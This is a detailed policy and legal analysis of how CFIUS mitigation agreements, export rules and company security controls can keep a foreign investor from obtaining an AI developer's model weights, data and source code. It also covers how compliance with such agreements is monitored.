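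This makes sense for an export rule, which has to cover every company in the country and shouldn't restrict weights that anyone can already download. It suits a private deal less well, because a monitor would need benchmark results for other companies' models to know whether a particular file was protected. The exemption for published weights is also risky where the investor controls the company, because the investor could remove the protection by having the company publish the weights.

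BIS extended the entry to models trained outside the United States on chips subject to US export controls, treating the chips as part of the "plant" that produced the weights. A developer in Paris using Nvidia chips would have had to follow American rules when sending its weights abroad, although BIS exempted many transfers to companies based in 18 friendly countries and territories. Fine-tuning or compressing the model on other chips would not have lifted the control. An agreement can't bind outsiders in this way, but it can cover the company's subsidiaries wherever they are.

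Drafters often borrow a definition from a regulation. Adagio's *US DPA Attachment 2*, a contract for sharing data with recipients outside the United States, takes its definitions of "countries of concern" and "covered persons" from the Justice Department's data security rule. This saves space and keeps the contract consistent with the law, but a repeal can affect the contract too. A 2025 contract that protected only "items controlled under 4E091" might now protect nothing. The parties could avoid this by copying the definition into the contract, or by referring to the regulation as it stood on a stated date.

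### Items a clause has to settle

Several kinds of file are close enough to weights, data or code that a court could go either way if the agreement doesn't mention them:

- Fine-tuned copies have had further training on new examples, so the numbers in the file are slightly different. BIS counted later training towards the total, which kept these copies under control. A contract that names "Model 5" and nothing else may not cover them.
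- Compressed copies store each weight with fewer digits, a technique called quantization. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 5.6 terabytes, but the published file is 1.56. BIS mentioned quantization only in its provision on foreign-trained models, so an exporter might have argued about compressed American ones.
- Partial copies may be useless alone, but someone could send a model in ten pieces. BIS set no minimum. Taken literally, a ban on "any part" also covers a chart of a few hundred weights in a research paper, so a contract might exempt small excerpts as long as they don't add up to more.
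- Intermediate checkpoints are snapshots that developers save during training. A snapshot taken after 9 × 10²⁵ operations was below BIS's threshold, and a recipient with enough chips could have done the remaining tenth itself.
- Small add-on weights, often called adapters, adjust the behavior of a larger model without changing its file. An adapter can be thousands of times smaller than the model. If it works with an open-weight model, a recipient needs nothing else from the company.
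- Training recipes are the settings, data mixtures and schedules that make a training run succeed. They may be in a configuration file, a slide deck or an engineer's head. The Mondaq summary notes that 4E091 did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code. A contract can list documents, but it has to ban "disclosure by any means" to cover a conversation.
- Synthetic data is training material that another model wrote. BIS dealt with it only when counting operations. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on a new model, 15 percent of them on unpublished text from its own older closed model, which took 5 × 10²⁵. Because that text accounted for more than a tenth of the training, BIS would have added both figures, plus the effort of generating the text, and the new model would have exceeded 10²⁶. The text itself remained uncontrolled.
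- Human feedback includes the ratings and corrections that people give to a model's answers. Developers may use it to train a separate "reward model" that predicts what people will prefer. A clause that protects the ratings but not the reward model leaves out a file that contains much of the same information.

A model that can reproduce its training data is harder to classify, because transferring the model, or even selling access to it, may also transfer the data. The Justice Department's data security rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, includes an example in which the American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health records in bulk. The chatbot can recite those records when prompted, and the subsidiary sells subscriptions to it worldwide, including to its parent.

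The department treats the sale to the parent as a prohibited sale of data, even though the license does not mention data and the chatbot has a different main purpose. The sale is prohibited if the subsidiary "knew or should have known" that a subscriber could get the records out. This goes further than the department's licensed algorithm example described earlier, in which the parties were deliberately evading the rule. A company could be liable even if it never tested whether its model reveals records. A mitigation agreement could reach the same result by protecting user records "in any form, including as outputs of a model", and by requiring the company to test whether the model reveals them.

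### Possession and access

A ban on possession stops the fund from holding a copy, and a ban on access can stop it from reaching the original. The Justice Department's data security rule defines access very widely. The definition (also on CustomsMobile) includes the ability to read, copy, decrypt, edit or view data in any form, regardless of any security measures in place, so encrypted records still count. If a drafter applied the same definition to an AI model, the fund's staff might be in breach whenever they used the company's chatbot. The clause therefore has to deal with several situations separately.

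#### Hosted use

A customer who types questions into a website has access to the model in the everyday sense but never possesses the weights. BIS left this kind of use unrestricted in 2025, but the Commerce Department took the opposite approach with Anthropic's models in June 2026. If the parties want the fund to be able to use the public service, the agreement should say so. It should also say whether the fund gets the same service as everyone else, since a version with fewer safeguards or higher usage limits would be more valuable.

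#### Remote administration

A technician in another country may run the company's servers without having a copy of anything on them, but could still make a copy, give someone else a password or switch off the logs. A ban on possession applies only once the copy exists, which is too late. The clause has to forbid the ability to do these things, for example by barring the fund and its contractors from holding administrator rights.

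The restriction also has to cover the staff of outside suppliers. In another of the Justice Department's examples, an American DNA-testing company stores its customers' genomes with a foreign cloud provider, which hires people living in a country of concern to manage the database. The department restricts neither the cloud contract nor the hiring, provided nobody is trying to evade the rule, because the provider is not a covered party. An agreement that names only the provider would also leave the staff's access unrestricted.

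#### Viewing code on a screen

Someone can read source code on a screen without transferring a file, so a transfer log may not record it. Fifty thousand lines of code at fifty lines to a screen fill a thousand screens, which a person with a phone could photograph in an afternoon. Copying weights this way is impractical because, at a thousand numbers to a screen, Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 billion screens. The word "view" is therefore necessary in a clause on code but not in one on weights. Export rules already treat letting a foreign person see controlled source code as a release if the viewing reveals it (15 CFR 734.15).

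#### Foreign staff

Suppose a Chinese citizen without permanent residence works for an AI developer in California. Under the ordinary deemed export rules, showing controlled technology to her counts as an export to China. BIS waived this rule for 4E091 if the employer had its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 friendly countries and territories. Under the data security rule, she counts as an American while she is in the United States, unless the Attorney General has designated her individually.

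If she moves back to Shanghai and keeps working remotely, the answers change. The BIS waiver covered only deemed exports, so it would not have covered sending her the weights there, which would have been an ordinary export. Under the data security rule, she becomes a covered person because she mainly lives in China. The term "foreign staff" does not specify whether the restriction depends on citizenship, residence, current location or employer, and these can give different results for the same person in the same month.

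### The White House accord and enforceable wording

A precise definition does little if the duty attached to it is vague. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the accord describes four layers of oversight for each company: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. None of these layers concerns the transfer of weights, but a mitigation agreement could include similar arrangements.

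Connor Martin, a former deputy director of CFIUS, wrote the criticism of the accord mentioned earlier, which the Council on Foreign Relations published on October 1. Besides objecting to "believe" and "should", he points out that the companies use "will" only once, to promise regular meetings on standards.

After describing the controls and audits, the companies say they are "committed to doing this", which sounds more like a commitment than their other lines. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that such a public promise has some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it could treat a company that breaks a public promise as deceiving people.

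Mehta is probably right that the accord has some legal effect, but the commission would first have to show what the company had promised. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist, notes in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. It also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company whose auditor spent one day on one model could plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

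Replacing "should" with "shall" would not fix this, because compliance with "the company shall implement robust internal controls" is nearly as hard to disprove. A usable version of the audit layer might read: "By March 31, 2027, the Company shall appoint an auditor that the Monitoring Agency has approved. The auditor shall test the access controls on Server Group 1 every quarter and send its report to the Monitoring Agency within 30 days." The agency could then check whether the company appointed an approved auditor by the deadline and whether each report arrived on time, without having to judge whether the controls are robust.

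A company can do exactly what the precise list requires and ignore an obvious risk that isn't on it. Drafters can reduce this problem by pairing a broad ban with narrow duties that leave evidence.

### A model clause (the author's own draft)

The clause below rewrites the fund's promise in the author's own words and does not come from any signed agreement. A real agreement, such as the draft that TikTok negotiated with CFIUS, is much longer.

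> 1. "Protected Items" means (a) all weights that the Company or its subsidiaries train, at any stage of training and in whole or in part, including fine-tuned, compressed and add-on weights; (b) the Company's source code and written training methods; and (c) its user records, human feedback and model-generated training data, in any form. Items already public when the parties sign are not Protected Items.
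> 2. From February 1, 2027, the Company shall keep Protected Items only on the systems named in Schedule A, all of them in the United States. It shall not publish a Protected Item without the Monitoring Agency's written consent.
> 3. The Investor shall not obtain, copy or view a Protected Item, hold administrator rights on a Schedule A system, or help anyone else do so. "The Investor" includes its affiliates and anyone they employ, pay or direct.
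> 4. The Investor may use the Company's models through its public service, on the same terms as other customers.
> 5. The Company shall log every login to a Schedule A system and every outgoing transfer above one gigabyte. It shall keep the logs for five years and send them to the Monitoring Agency by the tenth day of each month.
> 6. A party that knows or suspects a breach shall report it to the Monitoring Agency within three days.

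The clause has no computing threshold, because an agreement with one company can protect everything it trains and name the machines. This avoids the checkpoint problem but also covers trivial models, so the company would probably ask for a way to release some of them. Paragraph 2 will be unpopular with engineers, because their laptops would have to be listed on Schedule A or have their copies of the code removed. CFIUS lists reporting and record-keeping duties among its common terms. It also lists periodic certifications, which a fuller version of the clause would add.

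Suppose one of the company's engineers emails a 40-megabyte adapter to a consultant whom the fund pays for technical advice. The adapter works with an open-weight model that another company trained. Paragraph 1 still covers it because the paragraph lists add-on weights, and under paragraph 3, sending it to the consultant counts as sending it to the fund. This is a clear breach, but the email is far below the one-gigabyte limit, so it won't appear in the transfer logs. Lowering the limit to 10 megabytes would catch it, along with many harmless attachments.

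Paragraphs 3 and 4 conflict if the public chatbot shows an analyst at the fund a real customer's medical history. Paragraph 4 allows the analyst to use the chatbot, but paragraph 3 forbids viewing user records. It would be unfair to punish the fund for an answer it didn't ask for, and only the company can test the model in advance. Paragraph 4 should therefore add that the company shall test each model for disclosure of user records before release, and shall not offer the investor a model that fails. It should also excuse accidental viewing if the fund reports it and deletes the answer. Deliberate attempts to extract records would still be a breach.

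The clause fails outright in a third case. One of the company's engineers, who has no connection with the fund, spends August with her parents in the fund's home country. She logs in to a Schedule A server to fix a bug and reads some source code. She is not "the Investor", and the files stay on a server in the United States, so she breaks none of the six paragraphs. Anyone who can watch her screen, or make her hand over her password, could get access to the code.

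The obvious fix is to prohibit logging in to a Schedule A system from outside the United States. The logs would usually show a breach, although a user could hide one with software that disguises their location. But the rule would lock out American employees traveling abroad and any overseas team that keeps the service running at night. The company might accept it for the servers that hold weights, which few people need to access, but refuse it for source code, which most of its engineers use every day.

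## Building controls that keep weights, data and code in place

The model clause requires the company to keep its weights, data and code on listed systems, and forbids the fund from obtaining, copying or viewing them. It does not cover how the chief engineer should respond when the fund's board representative asks for a briefing on next year's model. It also cannot stop a badly written script from copying a checkpoint to an unlisted server. Companies use governance measures to handle requests and pressure from the investor, and technical measures to guard against copying.

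### Limiting what the investor can ask for

Board members can ask for reports, question managers and vote on who runs the company. Foreign-owned defense contractors have the most developed methods of limiting these powers. *Mitigation Agreements*, a guide from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), describes the board of a contractor under a special security agreement. The board has three outside directors, one or two directors who are also company officers, and one or two inside directors who represent the foreign owner. The outside directors and the officers are U.S. citizens with security clearances. They form a Government Security Committee, which oversees classified and export-controlled matters without the inside directors.

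CFIUS can require a similar committee at an AI developer. The fund's director would vote on budgets and hiring, but would leave the room and get no papers when the board discussed how the company trained its latest model. The fund then couldn't use its seat to learn the company's secrets or vote to share them. The arrangement works less well when business and technology are hard to separate. A request for money to buy 20,000 chips for a new training method reveals something about the method, so the committee would have to edit the request before the whole board saw it.

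Outside directors can have no earlier connection with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner, according to ISI Defense, a firm that advises contractors. This excludes people close to the owner, but also the company's former engineers, who might be best at spotting a secret in a training report. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* states that the directors must enforce the agreement and attend quarterly meetings. They can write rules and question managers, but quarterly meetings are too infrequent to catch a file as it is being transferred. The directors also owe the company the usual duties of a director, which can conflict with their duty to insulate it from its owner, for example when the owner offers a profitable research partnership.

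The government-approved security officer can refuse improper requests as they arrive, and might decide, for example, whether one of the fund's analysts may attend a product demonstration. The officer can do little after someone has already answered a request, or without the rank to overrule a senior engineer. The agreement should let the officer suspend an account or a transfer without asking a manager first.

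Proxy agreements and voting trusts go further and suit an owner that controls the company. Three DCSA-approved citizens vote the owner's shares and need the owner's consent only to sell the company or a substantial part of its assets, pledge its stock, merge or reorganize it, dissolve it, or file for bankruptcy. Under a voting trust, the owner also gives them legal title to the shares. Under either arrangement, the owner can't dismiss an executive for refusing to share weights, because it no longer votes on who runs the company.

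The company must be able to operate without its owner, which is difficult if the two share an email system, a payroll office or a cloud account. A buyer that wanted to merge its research team with the company's would get little from the purchase. Each agreement expires after five years, so a contractor that still has a foreign owner then needs a new agreement. Above all, a proxy board removes the owner's power to give orders but does not stop an employee from copying a file for money.

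Visits and messages need their own rules. CFIUS sometimes requires that a security officer, an outside monitor or the government approve visits by foreign nationals in advance, and it can restrict communication between the company and its investor. At contractors, the Government Security Committee decides how much notice the owner's staff must give for a routine visit, though under a proxy agreement no visit from the owner counts as routine.

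Requiring approval for visits keeps guests from wandering past engineers' screens, but a host may still explain too much. An approval should therefore list the rooms, topics and escort as well as the visitor's name. Logging emails discourages people from sending technical documents and preserves evidence if they do, though a telephone log usually shows only that two people spoke. If a fund holds a tenth of the shares, the company could route all contact with it through one or two named employees, which leaves the security officer far less to read.

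### Which attackers the technical controls can stop

Most writers on the subject use the security levels from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and five security levels. A company at Security Level 1 (SL1) can stop amateurs. At SL3 it can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and at SL5 it could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* judged that no company had reached SL3.

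Anthropic uses its own scale, and its ASL-3 standard differs from RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls and reports that 5.2 percent of staff work on security. The company's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on weights, according to the security blog rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). They include limits on outgoing data, two-person approval, a list of programs allowed to run, hardware security keys, restrictions on where cloud storage is located, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. The public version redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying them.

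Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. The standard doesn't cover states that target the company with new techniques, and Anthropic said in August that no frontier developer can yet stop them. It also doesn't cover "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An employee who could give the fund a copy of the weights would almost certainly be in that group. Two-person approval still applies to such employees, but Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 as a whole would stop them.

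Anthropic widened the exclusion in May 2025, the month it activated the standard, by amending a footnote that had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic 2026, version history). In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. A mitigation agreement that required "ASL-3 security, as amended" would have lost some protection against insiders without any decision by the government. Drafters should copy the controls they want into the agreement, as they should with definitions borrowed from a regulation.

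Companies may need help to stop insiders who work for a state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft written with security staff from AI developers, leaves open whether private vetting is good enough or needs government help. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the federal government should treat the developers' security as its own responsibility.

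### Separate networks, least access and two-person approval

The SL5 draft puts all sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, "weight enclaves", each in a single building, contain only the machines that must handle weights to train, run, adjust or study a model. Nobody can run a program in an enclave until staff have tested and signed it. Other researchers work elsewhere on the closed network. An outsider who steals an engineer's password can't use it from home, because the network can't be reached from there. The usual weakness is that people need to move updates and new data, and every exception they make for this reopens a route.

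No leading developer is known to work this way. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, which is when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It set a July 2027 target for most of the smaller improvements it listed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, describes what the company had done since April. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it, and fewer accounts have standing access to systems that hold weights. To make these changes, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

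Least access means that each person and program can reach only what a task requires. The talk *Security*, by one of the SL5 draft's contributors, mentions that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops. A researcher who wants to know how well a model answers medical questions doesn't need the weights. She can send the questions to a server that runs the model and get the scores back. Staff tend to keep their old permissions when they change teams, so the company has to remove unused access regularly. Automated accounts need the same treatment, and an agreement that restricts only "personnel" may not cover a program that can read every checkpoint.

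Two-person approval prevents anyone from accessing the weights alone. At Anthropic, an employee who needs them must use a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This makes one stolen account or one bribed engineer much less useful to an attacker. The control is weaker if the second person routinely approves requests without reading them, or reports to the person asking. The company in the example could require the security officer's team to approve any request to copy weights, and let colleagues approve requests to run them.

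Rules on location are easier to write. CFIUS can require a company to notify the government and receive no objection before it moves stored data. This stops a manager from shifting a backup to a cheaper data center abroad. It doesn't limit who can log in from abroad, which was the gap in the model clause when the engineer visited her parents.

### Encryption and protected hardware

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. If only the developer holds the keys, a storage provider that copies the files cannot read them. Deleting every copy of the key also makes every encrypted copy of the files useless, which is much better than a certificate of deletion, provided no one outside the developer ever had a readable copy. The agreement should therefore say who holds the keys and keep them away from the investor and any company it controls.

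A computer normally has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Some chips can now do this inside a protected area that the machine's administrator can't read. To get the decryption key, the chip sends the developer's key server a signed statement that identifies the chip and the program it is running, a step called attestation. If the program isn't on the approved list, the server doesn't release the key.

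This is an improvement on 2024, when Microsoft's president saw no good way to do it, but gaps remain. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the computer's main processor, so the AI chip doesn't control its own isolation. Commercial designs also aren't meant to resist physical attacks on the hardware. Operations that are each harmless could together reveal the weights, so someone has to check the approved programs in combination too. Chip makers need years to add such features. An agreement signed now that required complete "encryption in use" by next summer would probably commit the company to something it can't buy.

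### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Because model weights are large, a low limit makes them slow to steal. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary, but it expected later ones to be low enough that an intruder could hardly take the weights unnoticed, even after breaking through most other defenses.

A model with two trillion weights at one byte each takes up 2 terabytes. A data-center link of 100 gigabits a second carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, so it could move the file in 160 seconds. If the company lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers that hold the weights, moving the file takes 200 days. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any company's actual limits.

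The model clause only requires large transfers to be logged and the logs sent to the monitoring agency each month. Without a cap on outgoing data, a copy of the weights could be abroad weeks before an official opened the log. A cap that stretched the copying to 200 days would give the agency about six monthly logs before the copy was complete. The cap doesn't identify the thief, and the delay helps only if someone reads the logs. The company should base the cap on the smallest useful copy, because a version compressed to half a byte per weight would take only 100 days.

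A bandwidth cap could be set in software, which an intruder with enough control might change, or built into the wiring. The SL5 draft requires a physical limit at the edge of each weight enclave, so that the cap holds even when other defenses have failed. A line that can carry only one megabit a second moves at most 10.8 gigabytes a day, even if an intruder changes the software. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

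Capping outgoing data is harder for a public service, because it has to send data to its customers. Suppose the company's models write a trillion tokens a day. A token is about four characters of text, so the answers come to roughly 4 terabytes, twice the size of the weights. A single cap on all outgoing data would have to be higher, perhaps 5 terabytes to allow for busy days. On an ordinary day, 1 terabyte of the allowance would go unused, so someone could copy out all the weights in two days without exceeding the cap. With a cap of 4.1 terabytes, the copying would take 20 days, but a small rise in customer use would set off the alarm.

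The company therefore needs a separate limit on each path out of the weight servers:

- Answers to customers can have a large total but a small allowance per server. If 10,000 servers share the work, each sends about 400 megabytes a day. At twice that, one server would need 2,500 days to send a copy.
- Logs, backups and staff connections can share the cap of 10 gigabytes a day.
- Copies of the model for a new data center need the full 2 terabytes, so the company can close this path by default and open it only for a named transfer that two people have approved.

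An intruder who controls thousands of servers at once could combine their allowances for customer answers. A separate gateway that accepts only text and compares what each server sends with what customers asked for would make this harder. The model clause might add: "The Company shall set a daily limit on each outgoing connection from a weight server, list the limits in Schedule B, and block any transfer that exceeds them."

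### Why weights are easier to contain than data or code

The same cap of 10 gigabytes a day gives very different protection to other assets. The sizes below are illustrative, and the times assume that data leaves at a steady rate.

| Asset | Size | Time to leave under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: two trillion, one byte each | 2 terabytes | 200 days |
| Training text: 15 trillion tokens | 60 terabytes | About 16 years |
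| User records: 10 million people, one kilobyte each | 10 gigabytes | 1 day |
| Human feedback: one million rated answers, two kilobytes each | 2 gigabytes | About 5 hours |
| Source code: 50,000 lines | 2 megabytes | About 17 seconds |

The cap protects the training text best, though much of it may be public anyway. It barely protects the user records, the ratings or the code, which an investor couldn't get elsewhere.

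Weights are also easier to contain because few people need to touch them. A company can keep them in a few enclaves and let almost everyone else use the model through a server. Many more people handle training data, some of them outside the company. According to rud.is, roughly 50,000 people at Anthropic's human feedback vendors worked with its models for nearly a year up to April 2026, and only the vendors had vetted these workers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned that April that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The contractors got no weights or customer data.

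The useful controls for data therefore limit how much each person sees. A vendor's worker who rates answers can get one answer at a time on a web page, with names and account numbers removed and no button to download the rest. The company can keep the full set on its own systems and limit how many records each account can open per day, which suits small files better than a limit on gigabytes. CFIUS sometimes requires companies to review and approve third-party contracts before the third parties get access to systems or data, and that review could check for these limits. A vendor could still break its own rules, and a worker can remember or photograph what is on the screen.

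Code is the hardest of the three to contain because locking it in an enclave would slow the company's own research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting methods as a separate problem from protecting weights, and they list 44 ways to attack methods and define five security levels for them.

A company can still divide access to its code. In 2024 Anthropic planned several clearance levels for staff and separate permissions for training techniques and settings. An engineer who works on the chatbot's billing page would have no access to the training recipe, and the few dozen people who know the whole recipe could accept stricter terms. Anthropic also requires a second person to review some code changes to prevent sabotage, but this doesn't keep the code secret, because reviewers can already read it. An investor is most likely to learn a company's code and methods through visits, briefings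 and joint projects, so governance measures matter more than network controls for protecting them.

### Weights in a partner's cloud or on a customer's premises

Many developers run their models in other companies' data centers. The host owns the building and the machines, and its technicians may have administrator rights. A mitigation agreement with the developer doesn't bind the host unless the host signs it or the developer passes the duties on by contract.

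Anthropic requires its partners to match its own controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders, separation from other customers, and approval before anyone gets access to a deployed model. But in its August report, Anthropic expected to have more places to defend against attack as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies, according to rud.is. An agreement can address this by listing each hosted system, requiring the developer to hold the keys, and making the host report any change of location or staff access. The government may prefer an outside host that it trusts, as with Oracle's role at TikTok.

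These controls are harder to apply if the investor is also the host. Suppose the fund's home government owns a data center and wants the company's models to run there for local customers. Under the model clause, neither the fund nor its affiliates may hold administrator rights on a system with Protected Items, so someone independent would have to run the machines. A separate, guarded area like the one Microsoft considered for G42 would help, but the affiliate would still own the building and could cut the power or refuse entry to the developer's staff.

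A developer gives up most of its control when its model runs on a customer's own premises. A bank or an army may want the model on machines with no internet connection, so that its queries never leave the building. The developer can encrypt the weights, set the keys to expire, and put the hardware in a tamper-evident case. But the customer can keep the machine for as long as it likes, and current commercial chips aren't designed to resist physical attack. If the machine is offline, the developer can't see what happens to it or withdraw a key before it expires.

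*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes special hardware modules to protect weights where today's protected chips are not enough, including in national security settings. Until such modules are on sale, an agreement should treat installing a model on a customer's premises as handing over its weights. A developer that has promised to withhold its best model could offer these customers a smaller one whose loss it could accept.

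## Monitoring compliance and looking for a hidden copy

Once the fund, the company and the government have signed, officials need to check whether the promises are being kept. They mostly read what the company and its contractors send them, and occasionally visit.

### From the kick-off meeting to closure

Treasury chooses the monitoring agencies, and the law requires a compliance plan that says who is responsible, how and how often they will check, whether an outside firm will help, and what happens if the companies don't cooperate. CFIUS reports that every active agreement that took effect in 2025 has one. GAO found in 2024 that the Energy Department wrote a detailed plan for each agreement, while Homeland Security wrote none because it considered the agreement and its own guidance sufficient. A plan determines what evidence officials will ask for, but it isn't itself evidence about the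 company.

At the kick-off meeting, officials introduce the monitoring team and answer questions about what the agreement means. The company's engineers could ask whether an adapter for someone else's open-weight model is a Protected Item. If officials write the answer down, the company can't claim later that it misunderstood.

The next few months are the busiest. The company nominates a security officer, and the agencies interview the nominee. One agreement that GAO read allowed 14 days for this and required the officer to be a US citizen and resident, hold no other nationality, and be eligible for a Secret clearance. The company also writes its security policies and sends them for approval. Defense officials told GAO that agreements often give the agencies a fixed period to review such proposals, so an office that falls behind may lose its chance to reject a weak one. According to Treasury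 officials, most violations happen in this phase, while the company is still fitting the rules into its ordinary work.

Staff training produces attendance lists and perhaps test scores, which show that an engineer was told the rules if she later denies it. Regular reports provide more information. Under the model clause, the agency would get a monthly log of every login and large transfer. But the company writes the logs, so an official has to trust that nobody edited them unless the company sends them automatically to a system its administrators can't change.

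The company must also report suspected violations. Colin Costello, who represented the intelligence agencies at CFIUS from 2016 to 2020, told MLex (2026) that companies report most violations themselves and that the government often forgives first offenses. JD Supra notes that outside monitors, site visits and tips from the public reveal other violations. Self-reporting works much better for accidents, such as an engineer emailing the wrong attachment, than for deliberate copying, which the person responsible won't report and the company may not know about.

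An outside auditor looks back over a set period and decides whether the company complied, usually by testing a sample of records. An outside monitor works alongside the company continuously and reports to the agencies. In one of GAO's examples, a company had to replace certain software, and a monitor reviewed the work on site as it happened.

On site visits, officials interview executives and junior staff, inspect records and systems, and check the controls on doors and logins. They often bring specialists, such as Navy engineers or Energy Department physicists. At an AI developer, they could ask an engineer who should not have access to the weights to try to open the file while they watch. After one visit, officials told a company to rewrite a policy and the related training. Under Treasury's guidance, the agencies work out an agenda with the company beforehand, which saves time but also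 gives a dishonest company a chance to hide violations.

The last step is to terminate the agreement. In February 2025, Treasury told GAO that the committee had agreed to consider each agreement for termination every two years. Officials may end an agreement if the investor has sold its stake or the company has stopped making the technology. MLex counts eight terminations in 2021, 25 in 2024 and 23 in 2025.

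An AI developer still has reason to monitor an investor after it exits. A fund that has sold its shares no longer fears a forced sale, and it keeps any copy it made. The agreement should therefore require a final audit before closure, and the ban on holding or using Protected Items should continue afterwards.

The company pays for almost all of this, including the security officer, the training, the reports, the auditor and the monitor. The agencies pay for their own officials' time and travel. When public money is short, visits are the easiest thing to cut, and officials depend more on people the company pays.

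### Monitors paid by the company they watch

A monitor owes the parties no fiduciary duty, but the client still pays the monitor and could end the contract if the monitor upsets it.

CFIUS values outside monitors both for finding gaps in a company's procedures and for devising improvements, but these two jobs can conflict. A firm that designed a company's access controls will be reluctant to report months later that they don't work. *Third Party Monitors in CFIUS National Security Mitigation Agreements*, by Cook, Levesque and Shahid, describes monitors as serving both national security and American companies' access to foreign capital. All three work for Ankura, a consulting firm, and have a professional interest in presenting the two aims as compatible. The aims often are compatible, because a company that wants to comply benefits from good advice, but they conflict when the monitor finds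 something that could end the deal.

The agencies can vet the choice of firm and comment on the audit or monitoring plan. Some measures CFIUS adopted in 2025 require monitors, auditors, security officers and security directors to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest. CFIUS also expects security officers and directors to be available to meet officials without anyone else from the company present. Monitoring firms also have some financial incentive to be strict, because they need the agencies' approval for every new job and could lose more than one client's fee if officials came to see them as lenient.

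Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, so an agreement can also fix the monitor's fee for several years in advance, forbid the company to dismiss the monitor without the agency's consent, and require the monitor to send each report to the agency before the company sees a draft. It can assign the audit to a firm other than the one that advised on the controls. These terms add little to the cost of the monitoring.

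The government relies on outside firms partly because it has few staff. *Successful CFIUS Monitorships* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) described CFIUS's resources as scarce. By 2024, Treasury wanted to double its monitoring staff and depend less on outside monitors. Defense officials told GAO that the whole committee should make that choice.

### How often officials visit

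Officials made 40 visits in 2025, when there were 234 agreements. If they spread visits evenly at that rate, each agreement would get one about every six years. At the 2024 rate, which National Law Review puts at 79 visits for 242 agreements, each would get one about every three years.

CFIUS gives priority to complex agreements, serious risks and companies with a poor record, so it would probably visit a large AI developer with a foreign investor more often than a parts supplier. Even so, an average of about six years between visits is long enough for many generations of AI models. Treasury officials told GAO that visits should generally happen at least once a year, which would have required nearly six times as many as CFIUS made in 2025.

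The fall looks smaller over a longer period. MLex puts the average for the five years to 2025 at 47 visits, or 39 if 2024 is left out. On those figures, 2025 was an ordinary year after an unusually high 2024, but the number of visits in an ordinary year was already well below what officials thought necessary.

The law firm Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to staff departures, added duties under other security programs, and early pauses on spending and travel, rather than to a loss of interest in enforcement. Figures in the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* fit that explanation. The department's National Security Division made nine visits between October and December 2024 and only two in the following nine months. The government shutdown can't explain that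 drop, because it didn't begin until October 2025. The division had 209 active agreements in September 2025, some under CFIUS and the rest with telecommunications companies. At eleven visits a year, it would take 19 years to visit each one once.

### What GAO found and what has changed

GAO reported in April 2024 that the number of agreements had roughly quadrupled in a decade and that staffing hadn't kept up. The Defense Department wanted each case officer to handle about 15 agreements, but each had about 27. An officer with that caseload who works 1,800 hours a year has five or six hours a month per agreement to read logs, review policies, answer questions and plan visits. The Energy Department sometimes declined to lead on agreements in its own field because it lacked the staff.

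The agencies that monitor an agreement can order a company to correct a violation on their own, but they need the whole committee's consent to impose a fine, and the committee had no written procedure for deciding on fines. Officials said this delayed their response to violations. They also found violations hard to count, because agencies kept records differently and one self-reported violation could turn out to be several or none.

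GAO made five recommendations, and Treasury accepted all of them. GAO lists three as carried out:

- The committee has written procedures for reviewing and ending old agreements.
- Treasury has documented what its extra monitoring staff are for, including a target caseload for each person.
- The agencies began regular meetings about staffing in June 2025.

GAO listed the other two as open, based on information from April 2025. Treasury had drafted enforcement procedures, but the committee had not yet agreed to them, and Treasury had not finished analyzing how many monitoring staff it needs. In August 2025, GAO's *Treasury Priority Recommendations* named foreign investment as an area that needed attention. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June 2026 letter, highlights three other areas and doesn't mention whether Treasury has finished the enforcement procedures.

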